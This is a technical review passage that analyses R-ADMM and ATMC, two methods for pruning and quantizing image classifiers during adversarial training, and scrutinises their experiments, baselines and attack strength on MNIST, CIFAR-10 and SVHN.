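Narrowing a network reduces its number of weights by roughly the square of the reduction in width. The number of weights in a convolutional layer is proportional to its filters times its input channels, which are the outputs of the previous layer's filters. Cutting both to a sixteenth leaves 1/256 of the layer's weights. In the standard layout, ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million weights at $w=16$ and about 44,000 at $w=1$, so pruning from the first to the second gives a sparsity of 99.6%. Halving the width gives a sparsity of about 75%.

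Ye and colleagues trained against PGD attacks with 40 steps of 0.01 and a perturbation limit of 0.3 on MNIST, and ten steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They describe no separate attack for testing, so the robust accuracies in their main tables presumably come from the same PGD settings. Each CIFAR-10 network trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training images). If the loss was still falling at the end, they doubled the training time so that small networks trained from scratch would not do worse just because training had stopped too early. The ADMM stage ran for 30 rounds at $\rho=0.001$.

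### Which stages "concurrent" pruning includes

Ye and colleagues report results only for pruning a robust network of one width down to another, so their experiments must have involved more than the ADMM rounds in their pseudocode. The pseudocode includes no dense training before those rounds and no hard cut or retraining after them. The method's name, concurrent adversarial training and weight pruning, also sounds like a single run from random weights.

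The notes that Ye and colleagues released with their code list separate programs for normal and adversarial training but don't set out the stages. In the notes, they ask users to cite a companion paper on ordinary networks, *Progressive DNN Compression* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2019), whose method ends with a hard cut and retraining. Zhang and colleagues start from a pretrained network. The R-ADMM results therefore very probably include both pretraining and retraining, in adversarial form, with pruning and adversarial training concurrent only in the ADMM rounds between them.

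In the companion paper, Ye and colleagues also write the multiplier update in its consistent form, without the extra factor of $\rho$ that appears in R-ADMM's equations. This makes it more likely that the mismatch is an error in the 2019 write-up rather than in the experiments. The released code supports adversarial pruning only on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, it supports only ordinary pruning.

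### Narrow networks trained from scratch

Under normal training, the MNIST network at $w=1$ reached a clean accuracy of 98.25% but had no robustness. Under adversarial training, its clean and robust accuracy were both 11.35%, and the network at $w=2$ did no better. These networks had almost certainly learned to answer "1" for every image, since 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test images show the digit 1. The two accuracies are equal because an attack can't change a constant answer.

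The table gives robust accuracy (%) on MNIST under PGD at 0.3 for every pair of widths tested. The "from scratch" column is for networks trained directly at the smaller width. The column for inherited starting weights comes from a separate experiment on the lottery ticket hypothesis.

| Widths | From scratch | Inherited starting weights | R-ADMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 11.35 |
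| 4 to 1 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 89.41 |
| 8 to 1 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 92.16 |
| 16 to 1 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 87.79 |
| 4 to 2 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 91.77 |
| 8 to 2 | 11.35 | 90.19 | 93.93 |
| 16 to 2 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 89.95 |
| 8 to 4 | 91.38 | 94.66 | 94.27 |
| 16 to 4 | 91.38 | 91.63 | 94.77 |
| 16 to 8 | 93.51 | 95.49 | 95.44 |

Pruning from $w=8$ to $w=1$ gave a clean accuracy of 97.31% and a robust accuracy of 92.16%, slightly more robust than a network trained from scratch at four times the width. Starting from a wider network did not always help, since pruning from $w=16$ to $w=1$ gave a robust accuracy of 87.79%, lower than pruning from $w=4$. Pruning also failed when the wider network had itself failed to train, as happened from $w=2$ to $w=1$.

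Ye and colleagues first say the failures occur because a network with $w=1$ lacks the capacity for robustness. Their pruning results contradict this, since a pruned network of the same shape reached 92.16%. Suitable weights therefore exist, but adversarial training from random weights usually fails to find them. Later in the paper they give a similar explanation, that small networks get stuck at a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes but the loss is not at a minimum, while wide networks tend to converge.

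A further experiment by Ye and colleagues supports the later explanation more strongly than they acknowledge. They trained the $w=1$ network from scratch for 300 epochs with seven random initialization schemes and three optimizers, running each combination ten times and reporting average accuracy. Nineteen of the 21 combinations stayed at 11.35%. With the Adam optimizer and the common Kaiming normal scheme, only one of the ten runs succeeded, and the averages were 19.68% clean and 19.02% robust. If the other nine runs stayed at 11.35%, the successful one must have reached about 94.7% clean and 88.1% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy would then be slightly higher than that of the network that R-ADMM pruned from $w=16$.

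The other exception, Adam with uniformly distributed starting weights, averaged 78.86% clean accuracy and 70.47% robust accuracy. Seven perfect runs and three failures would average only 73.4%, so at least eight of the ten runs must have learned more than the constant answer. Ye and colleagues describe both exceptions as much worse than the pruned networks, but they compare an average that includes failed runs with individual pruned networks. Judging by the runs that worked, the gap at $w=1$ is probably a few points, and the contrast between 11% and 92% mainly reflects how often training fails to start.

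Other researchers have seen the same failure. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that small LeNets trained with PGD at 0.3 on MNIST always predicted one class, although the same networks became accurate classifiers under normal training. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) used a larger perturbation limit of 0.4 and repeated each experiment five times. When the learning rate rose gradually to one of its higher values, some runs did well and others never converged. At the lowest learning rate, raising the perturbation limit gradually worked better than raising the learning rate gradually. A small robust network may therefore need a more gradual start to training more than it needs to be pruned from a larger network, though Ye and colleagues did not test gradual starts.

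On CIFAR-10, the smallest LeNet also collapsed, to 10.00% accuracy, which is chance level for ten equally common classes. ResNet-18 trained successfully at every width, so it gives a better idea of what pruning adds when the small network can be trained from scratch. At $w=1$, it reached 57.16% clean accuracy and 34.40% robust accuracy from scratch, compared with 64.17% and 37.99% when pruned from $w=16$. At $w=2$, pruning raised robust accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.7 points, depending on the starting width.

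The starting width hardly mattered for the smallest ResNet. Pruned from $w=2$, it had a robust accuracy of 37.90%, almost the same as from $w=16$. So starting from a network only twice as wide as the target seems to give nearly all the benefit. The full-width dense network reached 49.31%, more than eleven points higher than any of these. R-ADMM makes a tiny network more robust than direct training does, but it cannot make up for most of the lost capacity.

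Some of the gain may also come from extra training. A pruned network goes through dense training, 30 ADMM rounds and retraining, while a network trained from scratch gets one long run. On MNIST, the network pruned from $w=16$ to $w=8$ was more robust than the dense network it came from (95.44% against 94.65%), which is hard to explain by filter removal alone.

### The lottery ticket test

Frankle and Carbin proposed a different explanation for why pruning works, the lottery ticket hypothesis, for normal training. Under this hypothesis, a large, randomly initialized network already contains a small subnetwork whose lucky starting weights let it match the full network when trained alone. To find one, researchers train the large network, prune it, and reset the surviving weights to their original values. If the hypothesis held under adversarial training, a narrow network with the right starting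 weights wouldn't need ADMM.

Ye and colleagues tested this on MNIST by adversarially training narrow networks from starting weights inherited from a wider one. They cite the pair 4 to 2, where the inherited weights gave 11.35% and R-ADMM gave 91.77%. They conclude that pruning in the adversarial setting falls outside the hypothesis. In the abstract, they go further and claim that a small network with inherited starting weights can achieve neither robustness nor high clean accuracy.

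Their own results don't support such a broad claim. Four of the ten pairs trained successfully. With weights inherited from $w=8$, the network at $w=2$ reached 97.36% clean accuracy and 90.19% robust accuracy, although training from scratch had failed at that width. For the pair 8 to 4, inherited weights gave slightly higher robust accuracy than R-ADMM (94.66% against 94.27%), and for 16 to 8 the two were practically equal. R-ADMM was better by more than three points for 8 to 2 and 16 to 4.

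At $w=1$ the claim fits the results, since all four attempts failed. But one of them was hardly a test, because the $w=2$ network that supplied the weights had never learned anything. The other three failures may be partly due to chance, because the experiment with different starting weights shows that the same small network can fail nine times and succeed the tenth, and the table appears to contain only one run per pair. The success in pruning from $w=8$ to $w=2$ could also be luck. The experiment shows that inherited weights are an unreliable way to train a very narrow network, but it doesn't rule out robust winning tickets.

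The test also differs from other lottery ticket studies, which mostly prune individual weights. Here the small network is a narrower copy, and the paper doesn't explain which of the wide network's filters supplied its starting weights. In *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) disputed the conclusion. They removed the 80% of weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the rest, and found subnetworks that trained well adversarially on CIFAR-10. Their learning speed depended heavily on the learning rate, the pruning ratio and the capacity of the network. With a large WideResNet, the approach cut total adversarial training time by up to 49%, including the time spent finding the subnetwork.

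Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, also found winning tickets under adversarial training. The later evidence therefore goes against the 2019 conclusion for larger networks and moderate sparsity, but it provides little information about networks with two filters in their first layer, where R-ADMM had its most striking successes.

### Other attacks on the MNIST networks

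Ye and colleagues checked the MNIST results with a second attack, the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack. Its loss compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the other classes and, unlike cross-entropy, keeps its gradient when a network is very confident. For every pruned network that had trained successfully, accuracy under C&W was between 0.1 points lower and 1.5 points higher than under PGD. Vanishing gradients are therefore unlikely to explain the high MNIST scores.

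They also attacked the pruned networks with adversarial examples made for the dense ones. Such transfer attacks are usually weaker because the attacker optimizes against the wrong network. They report that accuracy was always higher than under direct PGD, but there is one small exception. On the network pruned from $w=16$ to $w=8$, accuracy was 95.37% on examples made for the dense $w=16$ network and 95.44% under direct PGD. The transfer attack therefore succeeded on at least seven images in 10,000 where direct PGD failed.

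Neither check covers CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack did not exist yet, so the comparison between R-ADMM and prune-then-fine-tune depends on PGD alone, probably with only ten steps.

### ADMM against prune-then-fine-tune

For this comparison, Ye and colleagues pruned and then fine-tuned their ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Before fine-tuning, almost every pruned network's accuracy had fallen to 10%, the same as always predicting one class. The table compares the fine-tuned networks with R-ADMM's. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255, both in per cent. The last column gives R-ADMM's lead in robust accuracy, in percentage points.

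| Widths | Prune-then-fine-tune | R-ADMM | R-ADMM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 64.39 / 38.05 | 64.53 / 37.90 | −0.15 |
| 4 to 1 | 62.49 / 36.77 | 64.36 / 37.78 | +1.01 |
| 8 to 1 | 60.40 / 37.05 | 64.52 / 38.01 | +0.96 |
| 16 to 1 | 60.26 / 36.18 | 64.17 / 37.99 | +1.81 |
| 4 to 2 | 73.47 / 43.09 | 73.21 / 43.14 | +0.05 |
| 8 to 2 | 72.52 / 43.34 | 73.36 / 43.17 | −0.17 |
| 16 to 2 | 69.47 / 42.14 | 71.80 / 42.86 | +0.72 |
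| 8 to 4 | 78.64 / 45.19 | 78.12 / 45.49 | +0.30 |
| 16 to 4 | 78.59 / 46.17 | 78.85 / 47.19 | +1.02 |
| 16 to 8 | 80.79 / 46.40 | 81.83 / 48.00 | +1.60 |

R-ADMM has higher robust accuracy in eight of the ten pairs, and its average lead across all ten is 0.7 points. Its average lead in clean accuracy is 1.4 points, reaching about four points when a network at $w=8$ or $w=16$ shrinks to $w=1$. In this table, ADMM therefore most clearly improves accuracy on unmodified images, though the paper stresses a different benefit.

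Ye and colleagues observe that R-ADMM does better when the two widths are far apart. Its lead in robust accuracy is largest for the pair 16 to 1, which fits this observation, but the second largest lead is for 16 to 8, which only halves the width. Starting width also seems to matter, since R-ADMM leads by an average of 1.3 points across the four pairs that start from $w=16$ and by 0.3 points across the other six.

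The case for ADMM is weaker at the narrowest widths if the starting width can also be chosen. Prune-then-fine-tune produced the most robust networks at both $w=1$ (starting from $w=2$) and $w=2$ (starting from $w=8$). Its margin over R-ADMM's best network is less than 0.2 points in both cases, so the methods are level. R-ADMM is less sensitive to a poor choice of starting width at these widths. Its robust accuracy at $w=1$ stays close to 38% whatever the starting width, while that of prune-then-fine-tune drops to 36.18% from $w=16$. At $w=4$ and $w=8$, R-ADMM beats the best simple alternative by 1.0 and 1.6 points.

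Pruning from width 16 to width 1 with R-ADMM gave 3.6 points more robust accuracy than training the narrow network from scratch. The simpler method, prune-then-fine-tune, gave 1.8 points more. For 16 to 2 and 16 to 8, however, prune-then-fine-tune did worse than training from scratch, which R-ADMM never did for any pair.

The leads of 1.6 and 1.8 points are probably real, but most of the others could plausibly change sign in a second run. Each result seems to come from one training run. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone gives an accuracy near 40% a standard error of about half a point. Testing both methods on the same images reduces the error in the difference, but variation between training runs adds an unknown amount to it.

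Ye and colleagues add to the doubt by reporting each network at the point in training where its average loss on clean and adversarial *test* images was lowest. Selecting on the test set makes every figure somewhat optimistic. The bias probably affects both methods, but it favors the one whose accuracy fluctuates more during training, so it may not cancel out in the comparison.

Training time is another possible explanation for R-ADMM's lead. Thirty ADMM rounds involve a lot of adversarial training, and the appendix doesn't specify whether prune-then-fine-tune got an equal amount for ResNet-18. Ye and colleagues do report one experiment with equal training time, on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small grey images of clothing in ten classes. It compared R-ADMM with prune-then-fine-tune and with proximal gradient descent, which takes a gradient step on the adversarial loss and then projects the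 weights directly onto the sparse set. Like ADMM, proximal gradient descent trains and prunes together, but it has no second copy of the weights and no multiplier, so it sets removed weights to zero immediately.

At high pruning rates, both alternatives failed and ADMM gave good results. This is the best evidence in the paper that ADMM itself matters, since neither longer training nor simultaneous pruning can explain the difference. But Ye and colleagues report this result in a single sentence, without accuracies, pruning rates or the number of runs. The network was again a LeNet, so the failures may be the same collapse to a constant answer that occurred on MNIST. If so, ADMM helped by keeping a fragile network trainable, and that advantage may not carry over to networks that train easily.

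Both methods removed the same share of filters from every layer, which may lower robust accuracy more than using the weaker of the two methods does. When Wang and colleagues removed 90% of the weights of VGG-16 by magnitude and retrained it, robust accuracy under 100-step PGD at 8/255 was 44.4% if they ranked the weights across all layers together and 42.0% if they removed the same share from each layer. This 2.4-point gap exceeds R-ADMM's largest lead over the other method.

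### Filters, columns and single weights

Ye and colleagues also compared three pruning patterns within R-ADMM, pruning VGG-16 and ResNet-18 from $w=16$ to each smaller width on CIFAR-10. Pruning single weights gave the best clean and robust accuracy, followed by column pruning and then filter pruning. With single weights pruned, accuracy also fell little as the target size shrank. Ye and colleagues suggest that these results arise because filter pruning must keep or remove whole groups of weights, and because sparsity counteracts the overfitting that adversarial training tends to cause.

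The order is plausible, but the size of the differences is hard to interpret because "pruned to $w=1$" has no obvious meaning when individual weights are removed. The paper says that pruning a network by half halves the size of each layer. If this means that weight pruning to $w=1$ keeps a sixteenth of the weights in each layer, sparsity is about 94%. Filter pruning to the same nominal width also removes input channels and leaves roughly 1/256 of the weights. The weight-pruned network would then have sixteen times as many weights left, which could account for much of its advantage and for its nearly constant accuracy. If Ye and colleagues instead matched the number of weights, the comparison is fair and the advantage is impressive.

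In ResNet-18, a shortcut connection adds the output of one layer to the output of another, so a channel disappears from the sum only if every layer that feeds it loses the matching filter. R-ADMM's projection ranks each layer's filters separately, and the paper doesn't describe any rule for removing matching filters across layers. The pruned ResNets may therefore be somewhat larger in practice than dense networks of the same nominal width.

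Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by pruning pairs of consecutive layers and leaving the shortcuts alone. After they removed 90% of the filters by magnitude and retrained ResNet-18, its robust accuracy under 100-step PGD at 8/255 was 46.2%, compared with 49.4% for the dense network. R-ADMM removed 87.5% of the filters when it pruned from $w=16$ to $w=2$, and robust accuracy fell from 49.3% to 42.9%. But by leaving the shortcut channels intact, Wang and colleagues probably kept about a tenth of the weights, several times as many as the $w=2$ network has, so their smaller drop doesn't make magnitude pruning the better method.

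*Adversarial Robust Model Compression Using In-Train Pruning* (2021) reports that its method for removing whole channels achieved clean accuracy 6.21 points higher than R-ADMM's at 85% channel pruning, with similar robustness.

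## ATMC: pruning, factorization and quantization under one adversarial objective

Adversarially trained model compression (ATMC), like R-ADMM, compresses a network during adversarial training. Gui, Wang and colleagues presented it in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* at NeurIPS 2019, two months after R-ADMM appeared. R-ADMM uses ADMM to remove weights, but ATMC removes them with projected gradient descent, a simpler technique, and uses ADMM only to reduce the number of bits per weight. With 0.5% of the weights left, ATMC's networks were about three points more robust than networks that were pruned and then fine-tuned, but ADMM contributed little or nothing to that lead.

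### Splitting each weight matrix in three

The weights of a layer form a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. In a convolutional layer, each filter becomes one row. ATMC does not prune $W$ directly. It writes the matrix as a product plus a correction,

$$W=UV+C,$$

and limits the number of nonzero entries in $U$, $V$ and $C$ together.

A 100-by-100 matrix in which every row is a multiple of the same row may have 10,000 nonzero entries, but one column of $U$ and one row of $V$ can represent it with 200 numbers. If ten entries break the pattern, $C$ can correct them with ten more. Plain pruning to the same 210 numbers would have to remove about 98% of the entries. Trained layers are never this regular, so the savings from factorization in practice have to be measured.

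Most factorization methods fix the inner dimension of the product in advance. In *Adversarially Trained Model Compression*, an earlier draft from February 2019, Gui, Yu and colleagues leave this dimension at full size and find that a tight sparsity limit still zeroes out whole columns of $U$ and rows of $V$. They also limit how many entries of $U$ may differ from the identity matrix, because keeping $U$ close to the identity made training much more stable. If $U$ is exactly the identity, then $W=V+C$ and the factorization does nothing, so ordinary pruning is a special case of ATMC.

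The full problem has two constraints:

$$\min_{\theta}\ F(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\left(\|U_i\|_0+\|V_i\|_0+\|C_i\|_0\right)\le k\quad\text{and}\quad\theta\in Q_b$$

Here $F$ is the adversarial loss and $\theta$ stands for the entries of all the $U$, $V$ and $C$ matrices. The first constraint sets a single limit for the whole network, so, unlike in R-ADMM, some layers can keep a larger share of their weights than others. The second constraint, quantization, requires the network to be in $Q_b$, the set of networks in which each matrix has at most $2^b$ distinct nonzero values. With $b=8$, a nonzero entry can be stored as a one-byte code that points into a table of 256 values.

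Density in ATMC is $k$ divided by the number of weights in the original network, so it counts nonzeros in the factors, and the multiplied-out $W$ can have many more. To benefit from the compression, a device has to store $U$, $V$ and $C$ separately and compute $U(Vx)+Cx$ for each input $x$.

### Projection for the zeros, ADMM for the values

Each constraint is easy to enforce alone. Keeping the $k$ largest entries satisfies the first, and rounding to a few well-chosen levels satisfies the second. Enforcing both at once is harder, because whether an entry should become zero depends on which other levels are available. *ADMM-NN* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) avoids this difficulty in ordinary networks by using ADMM first to prune the weights and then to quantize those that remain.

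ATMC gives the weights a second copy, $q$, and puts the limit on values there. The sparsity limit stays on the trained copy $\theta$. With $u$ as the scaled multiplier and $\gamma$ as the learning rate, each round has four steps:

1. **Attack.** PGD alters the batch of images to raise the loss.
2. **Training and pruning.** Take one gradient step and keep only the $k$ largest entries: $\theta\leftarrow\Pi_k\left(\theta-\gamma\left[\nabla F(\theta)+\rho(\theta-q+u)\right]\right)$.
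3. **Quantization.** Replace $q$ with a quantized version of $\theta+u$.
4. **Multiplier update.** Add the remaining disagreement: $u\leftarrow u+\theta-q$.

The third step uses k-means clustering with one cluster fixed at zero. For each matrix, it starts with $2^b$ nonzero levels plus zero and assigns every entry to the nearest level. It then moves each nonzero level to the mean of its entries. It repeats the assignment and averaging until the assignments stop changing, then replaces every entry with its level.

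For example, suppose the entries are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.1, −0.05 and −0.6, and the levels are zero and two nonzero values that start at 0.9 and −0.6. The first three entries go to 0.9, the next two to zero and the last to −0.6. The first nonzero level then moves to the mean of its entries, 0.7, and nothing changes after that, so the result is 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0, 0 and −0.6. Without a level at zero, 0.1 and −0.05 would have gone to nonzero levels, and entries that had already been pruned could have come back as small nonzero values.

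K-means finds a good set of levels but not always the best one, so this projection is approximate, unlike the exact projection onto the sparsity limit. K-means also produces unevenly spaced levels. Ren and colleagues used evenly spaced levels because they suit hardware better, although they acknowledge that arbitrary levels should give more compression.

### Which copy goes into the device

R-ADMM trains a dense copy of the weights and pulls it towards a sparse one, so it needs a hard pruning step at the end. ATMC's trained copy, $\theta$, satisfies the sparsity limit after every step, and the pseudocode returns $\theta$. But $\theta$ need not satisfy the limit on distinct values, which applies to $q$. The copy $q$ may also have more than $k$ nonzeros, since $\theta+u$ can be nonzero where $\theta$ is zero.

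If the two copies agree exactly at the end of training, the choice doesn't matter. Otherwise, getting a true 8-bit network requires rounding $\theta$ once more, a step Gui and colleagues don't describe. Their released training commands include a k-means option that, going by its label, works on the nonzero entries and keeps one centre at zero. They probably ran a final pass of that kind over $\theta$, since it would preserve the zeros and leave at most 256 distinct nonzero values per matrix. The same commands set a quantization interval of 10, so the code probably runs k-means less often than the pseudocode does.

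### Why the 32-bit version has no ADMM in it

Gui and colleagues report results for 8-bit and 32-bit versions of ATMC. At 32 bits, the limit on distinct values has no practical effect, because a matrix could have about four billion of them. The quantization step then returns its input unchanged, so $q=\theta+u$. Since $u$ starts at zero, $q$ equals $\theta$ after every round and $u$ never moves. The penalty term $\rho(\theta-q+u)$ is therefore zero each time the training step uses it, and the update reduces to

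$$\theta\leftarrow\Pi_k\left(\theta-\gamma\nabla F(\theta)\right).$$

This is projected gradient descent on the factored weights. Whatever the 32-bit version gains over other methods, it gains without ADMM.

The February draft used exactly this update, without ADMM or quantization during training. Gui and colleagues still found a clear advantage over prune-then-fine-tune for a ResNet with 21 million weights on CIFAR-10. At 0.1% density, robust accuracy was 53.7% for ATMC and 45.3% for prune-then-fine-tune. ATMC's lead shrank to 2.3 points at 0.5% density and to less than half a point at 5% and 10%. In the HYDRA paper, Sehwag and colleagues group ATMC with R-ADMM as ADMM-based pruning, which is misleading for any result about sparsity alone.

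The two techniques also differ in how a removed weight can return. In ADMM, the multiplier accumulates pressure over many rounds until the weight re-enters the kept set. Projected gradient descent resets a removed weight to zero at every step. The weight can return only if a single gradient step makes it larger than the smallest kept weight, that is, if

$$\gamma\left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta_j}\right|>\min_{i\ \text{kept}}|\theta_i|.$$

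This is the condition for a mask to change under ADMM, with $\gamma$ in place of $1/\rho$. In the earlier two-weight ADMM example, magnitude pruning keeps the wrong weight, $a$, and projected gradient descent corrects this only if the learning rate exceeds $1/3.2\approx0.31$. Gui and colleagues' commands use learning rates of 0.01 and 0.005. A rate of 0.01 corresponds to $\rho=100$, whereas R-ADMM used $\rho=0.001$. Projected gradient descent should therefore stay much closer to the initial magnitude mask than R-ADMM does, mostly exchanging weights that have shrunk almost to zero.

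### How much comes from joint training

Gui and colleagues' two most useful baselines remove the parts of ATMC one at a time. Adversarial pruning (AP) prunes weights by magnitude and then fine-tunes. A-$\ell_0$ prunes and trains together by applying projected gradient descent to the ordinary weight matrices, without factorization or quantization. The difference between AP and A-$\ell_0$ is therefore the gain from joint training, and that between A-$\ell_0$ and 32-bit ATMC is the gain from factorization.

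The table gives robust accuracy (%) for ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255.

| Density | AP | A-$\ell_0$ | ATMC, 32 bits | ATMC, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45.69 | 48.13 | 48.75 | 48.10 |
| 0.1% | 33.98 | 35.32 | 36.08 | 35.29 |

At 0.5% density, 32-bit ATMC leads AP by 3.1 points, of which joint training accounts for 2.4 and factorization for 0.6. At 0.1%, it leads by 2.1 points, with 1.3 from joint training and 0.8 from factorization. The 8-bit version, the only one that uses ADMM, is level with A-$\ell_0$ at both densities. Factorization seems to gain a little accuracy, and 8-bit quantization seems to lose about the same amount.

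The gain from factorization is small enough that it could be partly noise, though it appears at both densities. In the February draft, low-rank factorization alone did much worse than pruning, reaching 48.5% robust accuracy at 1% density, compared with 69.0% for AP and 70.9% for ATMC.

In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), one anonymous reviewer doubted that joint optimization was much better than the two-step approach, noting that the two methods' curves in the submitted paper were almost the same. Gui and colleagues called the advantage notable and consistent in their published reply, but their figures there for 1% density are closer to the reviewer's reading. Under PGD at 8/255, AP, which prunes and then fine-tunes, reached 48.8%, 32-bit ATMC 50.3% and 8-bit ATMC 48.6%. So 8-bit ATMC was slightly less robust than AP at this density, though it used a quarter as many bits for each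 value.

According to the reply, any gain over A-$\ell_0$ also comes from the new way of writing the weights, not from joint training, which both methods share. On SVHN at 0.1% density, the gain was about two points of robust accuracy and five of clean accuracy, larger than on CIFAR-10.

Another experiment in the reply used WRM instead of PGD for both training and testing. WRM limits the overall size of the change rather than the change to each pixel. At 0.1% density, robust accuracy was 69.5% for AP, 72.6% for A-$\ell_0$ and 73.1% for 32-bit ATMC, so joint training again provided most of the gain. At 5% and 10% density, A-$\ell_0$ was slightly worse than AP, and ATMC's small advantage (1.0 and 0.6 points) came entirely from factorization. Joint training and pruning seems to help only when very few weights remain.

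The largest gap was with ResNet101, a much deeper network. At 0.08% density, AP had a clean accuracy of 56.0% and a robust accuracy of 32.5%. The joint method had 64.2% and 40.2%, a lead of about eight points on both measures. At 0.5% density, its lead in robust accuracy was only 1.6 points. The reply labels the joint method's results 32-bit ATMC, while the published paper labels them A-$\ell_0$. If the published labels are right, the eight-point lead didn't require factorization either. Under both labels, the method used projected gradient descent without ADMM.

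A-$\ell_0$'s results weaken one of Ye and colleagues' arguments for R-ADMM, that proximal gradient descent failed on FashionMNIST. A-$\ell_0$ is essentially the same algorithm as proximal gradient descent, and it beat prune-then-fine-tune on CIFAR-10 with a thousandth of the weights left. The settings differ a great deal, but the failure they saw is evidently not a general property of the technique.

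### Training time, layer budgets and weak attacks

The gain from joint training may owe something to longer training. The released commands for CIFAR-10 at 0.5% density run in stages:

| Stage | Starting point | Epochs | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense adversarial training | Random weights | 200 | 0.05 |
| Projected gradient descent, no factorization | Dense network | 200 | 0.01 |
| 32-bit ATMC | Sparse network from the previous stage | 200 | 0.005 |
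| 8-bit ATMC | 32-bit ATMC network | 150 | 0.005 |

In these commands, 32-bit ATMC starts from what is effectively a finished A-$\ell_0$ network and trains it for another 200 epochs. Unless the A-$\ell_0$ baseline also received those extra epochs, the 0.6 to 0.8 points credited to factorization could come from the additional training. In their reply to the reviewers, Gui and colleagues say ATMC's training time is comparable to that of AP and A-$\ell_0$, but they don't give the number of epochs for each.

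Layer budgets could explain part of the difference between AP and A-$\ell_0$. A-$\ell_0$ has one limit for the whole network, so it can keep more weights in the layers that need them. The February draft describes AP as keeping the largest weights but does not specify whether it ranks them across the network or within each layer. Wang and colleagues gained 2.4 points on VGG-16 by ranking across all layers, which is as much as A-$\ell_0$'s entire lead over AP at 0.5% density. If AP kept the same share of weights in every layer, joint training might add very little.

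The tests are fairly weak. The paper's default perturbation limit for CIFAR-10 and SVHN is 4/255, half the usual one, and its default attack is PGD with only seven steps. Gui and colleagues say in the reply that they started the attack from random points in all experiments, and that 32-bit ATMC at 0.5% density still had a robust accuracy of 62.4% on CIFAR-10 after 40 steps, apparently at the default limit. They add that it still beat the baselines under this attack, but don't give the baselines' scores.

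The draft's absolute figures are less trustworthy. Its stated perturbation limit is 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 15/255. At that limit, ATMC's robust accuracy of 75.5% at 10% density would be far above that of Mądry and colleagues' dense network at the smaller limit of 8/255. The limit may have applied to rescaled pixels, since dividing CIFAR-10 pixel values by their standard deviation, a common preparation step, turns 4/255 into roughly 0.06.

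The attack in the draft also took only three steps, and at every density it was weaker than a one-step attack. At 0.1% density, for example, ATMC's robust accuracy was 53.7% under the three-step attack and 50.9% under the one-step attack. An iterative attack that works properly should reduce accuracy at least as much as a one-step attack, so the reported robust accuracies are surely too high. The comparison between ATMC and AP may still hold, because AP was tested with the same attacks and had lower robust accuracy under both.

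### Quantizing during training or afterwards

ADMM's own contribution can only appear in the 8-bit results, and the paper's best evidence that ADMM is useful comes from the published SVHN experiment. At 0.1% density, ATMC with joint quantization had a robust accuracy of 40.28%, compared with 35.33% when quantization came after training. In their reply, Gui and colleagues describe such a baseline as 32-bit ATMC followed by uniform 8-bit rounding, and say that it lost up to five points of both clean and robust accuracy, which fits these figures.

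Quantizing A-$\ell_0$ as a separate, later step gave worse results than 8-bit ATMC. On SVHN, robust accuracy was 1.5 points lower at 1% density, 2.1 points lower at 0.5% and 8.1 points lower at 0.1%.

The five-point gap has more than one possible cause. The joint method uses k-means levels fitted to each matrix, while the baseline rounds to evenly spaced levels. The joint method also gets further adversarial training, 150 epochs in the released CIFAR-10 commands, during which the remaining weights can adapt to the rounding. Gui and colleagues did not report a closer test of ADMM, which would apply k-means to the finished 32-bit network and then fine-tune the 256 levels of each matrix adversarially for the same number of epochs.

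In the February draft, uniform 8-bit quantization after training changed the robust accuracy of ATMC networks on CIFAR-10 by at most 0.2 points at any density from 0.1% to 10%. Joint quantization in the published paper lowered it by 0.7 to 0.8 points. The two experiments used different attacks, so they don't establish that joint quantization is harmful, but they also provide no evidence that CIFAR-10 networks need it.

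The draft's results for AP are very different and hard to believe. After the same uniform rounding, AP's clean accuracy fell from 90.1% to 15.4% at 1% density, from 92.0% to 84.0% at 5% and from 92.1% to 45.2% at 10%. The damage did not shrink steadily as density rose, as it should have if sparse networks were too fragile for 8 bits, so this looks more like a problem with the rounding. For example, a single very large weight can space the levels of a uniform grid so far apart that most of the other weights round to the same few values.

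HYDRA's quantization experiment supports this suspicion. Sehwag and colleagues took an adversarially trained VGG-16 pruned to 1% density and quantized it without any joint training. They report that clean and robust accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point at 8 bits. Clean accuracy was 73.1% at 12 bits, the same as without quantization, and 72.7% at 8 bits. The unpruned network lost a similar amount, so heavy pruning had not made the network noticeably more sensitive to rounding.

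The evidence for the robustness half of HYDRA's finding is weaker. Sehwag and colleagues considered PGD unsuitable because their quantized networks had discontinuous gradients. They presumably rounded the activations (each layer's outputs) as well as the weights, since rounding only the weights would leave the gradients with respect to the image usable. Instead of PGD, they used the Square Attack, which needs no gradients, and adversarial examples made for the unquantized network.

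Under these attacks, the pruned network seemed to become more robust as precision fell. From 12 bits to 8, robust accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.0% under the transferred examples and from 52.4% to 61.2% under the Square Attack, then to 65.4% under the Square Attack at 6 bits. This 13-point gain probably overstates any real improvement, because the Square Attack is a random search guided by small changes in the output scores, which rounding can hide. The transferred examples are also weak, since the unquantized network's robust accuracy was only 41.7% under fifty-step PGD. The experiment is therefore good evidence that clean accuracy survives 8-bit quantization, but much weaker evidence that robust accuracy does. ATMC's constraint covers only the weights, so PGD remains a reasonable test for its 8-bit networks.

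Joint quantization has thus been shown to help on one dataset at 0.1% density, where each remaining weight matters more and rounding errors have fewer weights over which to average out. At 1% density, rounding the weights of a finished network may well be enough. Newer work, such as *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025), combines compression with certified training, which aims for robustness that can be proved rather than measured by attacks.

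### What an 8-bit sparse network takes to store

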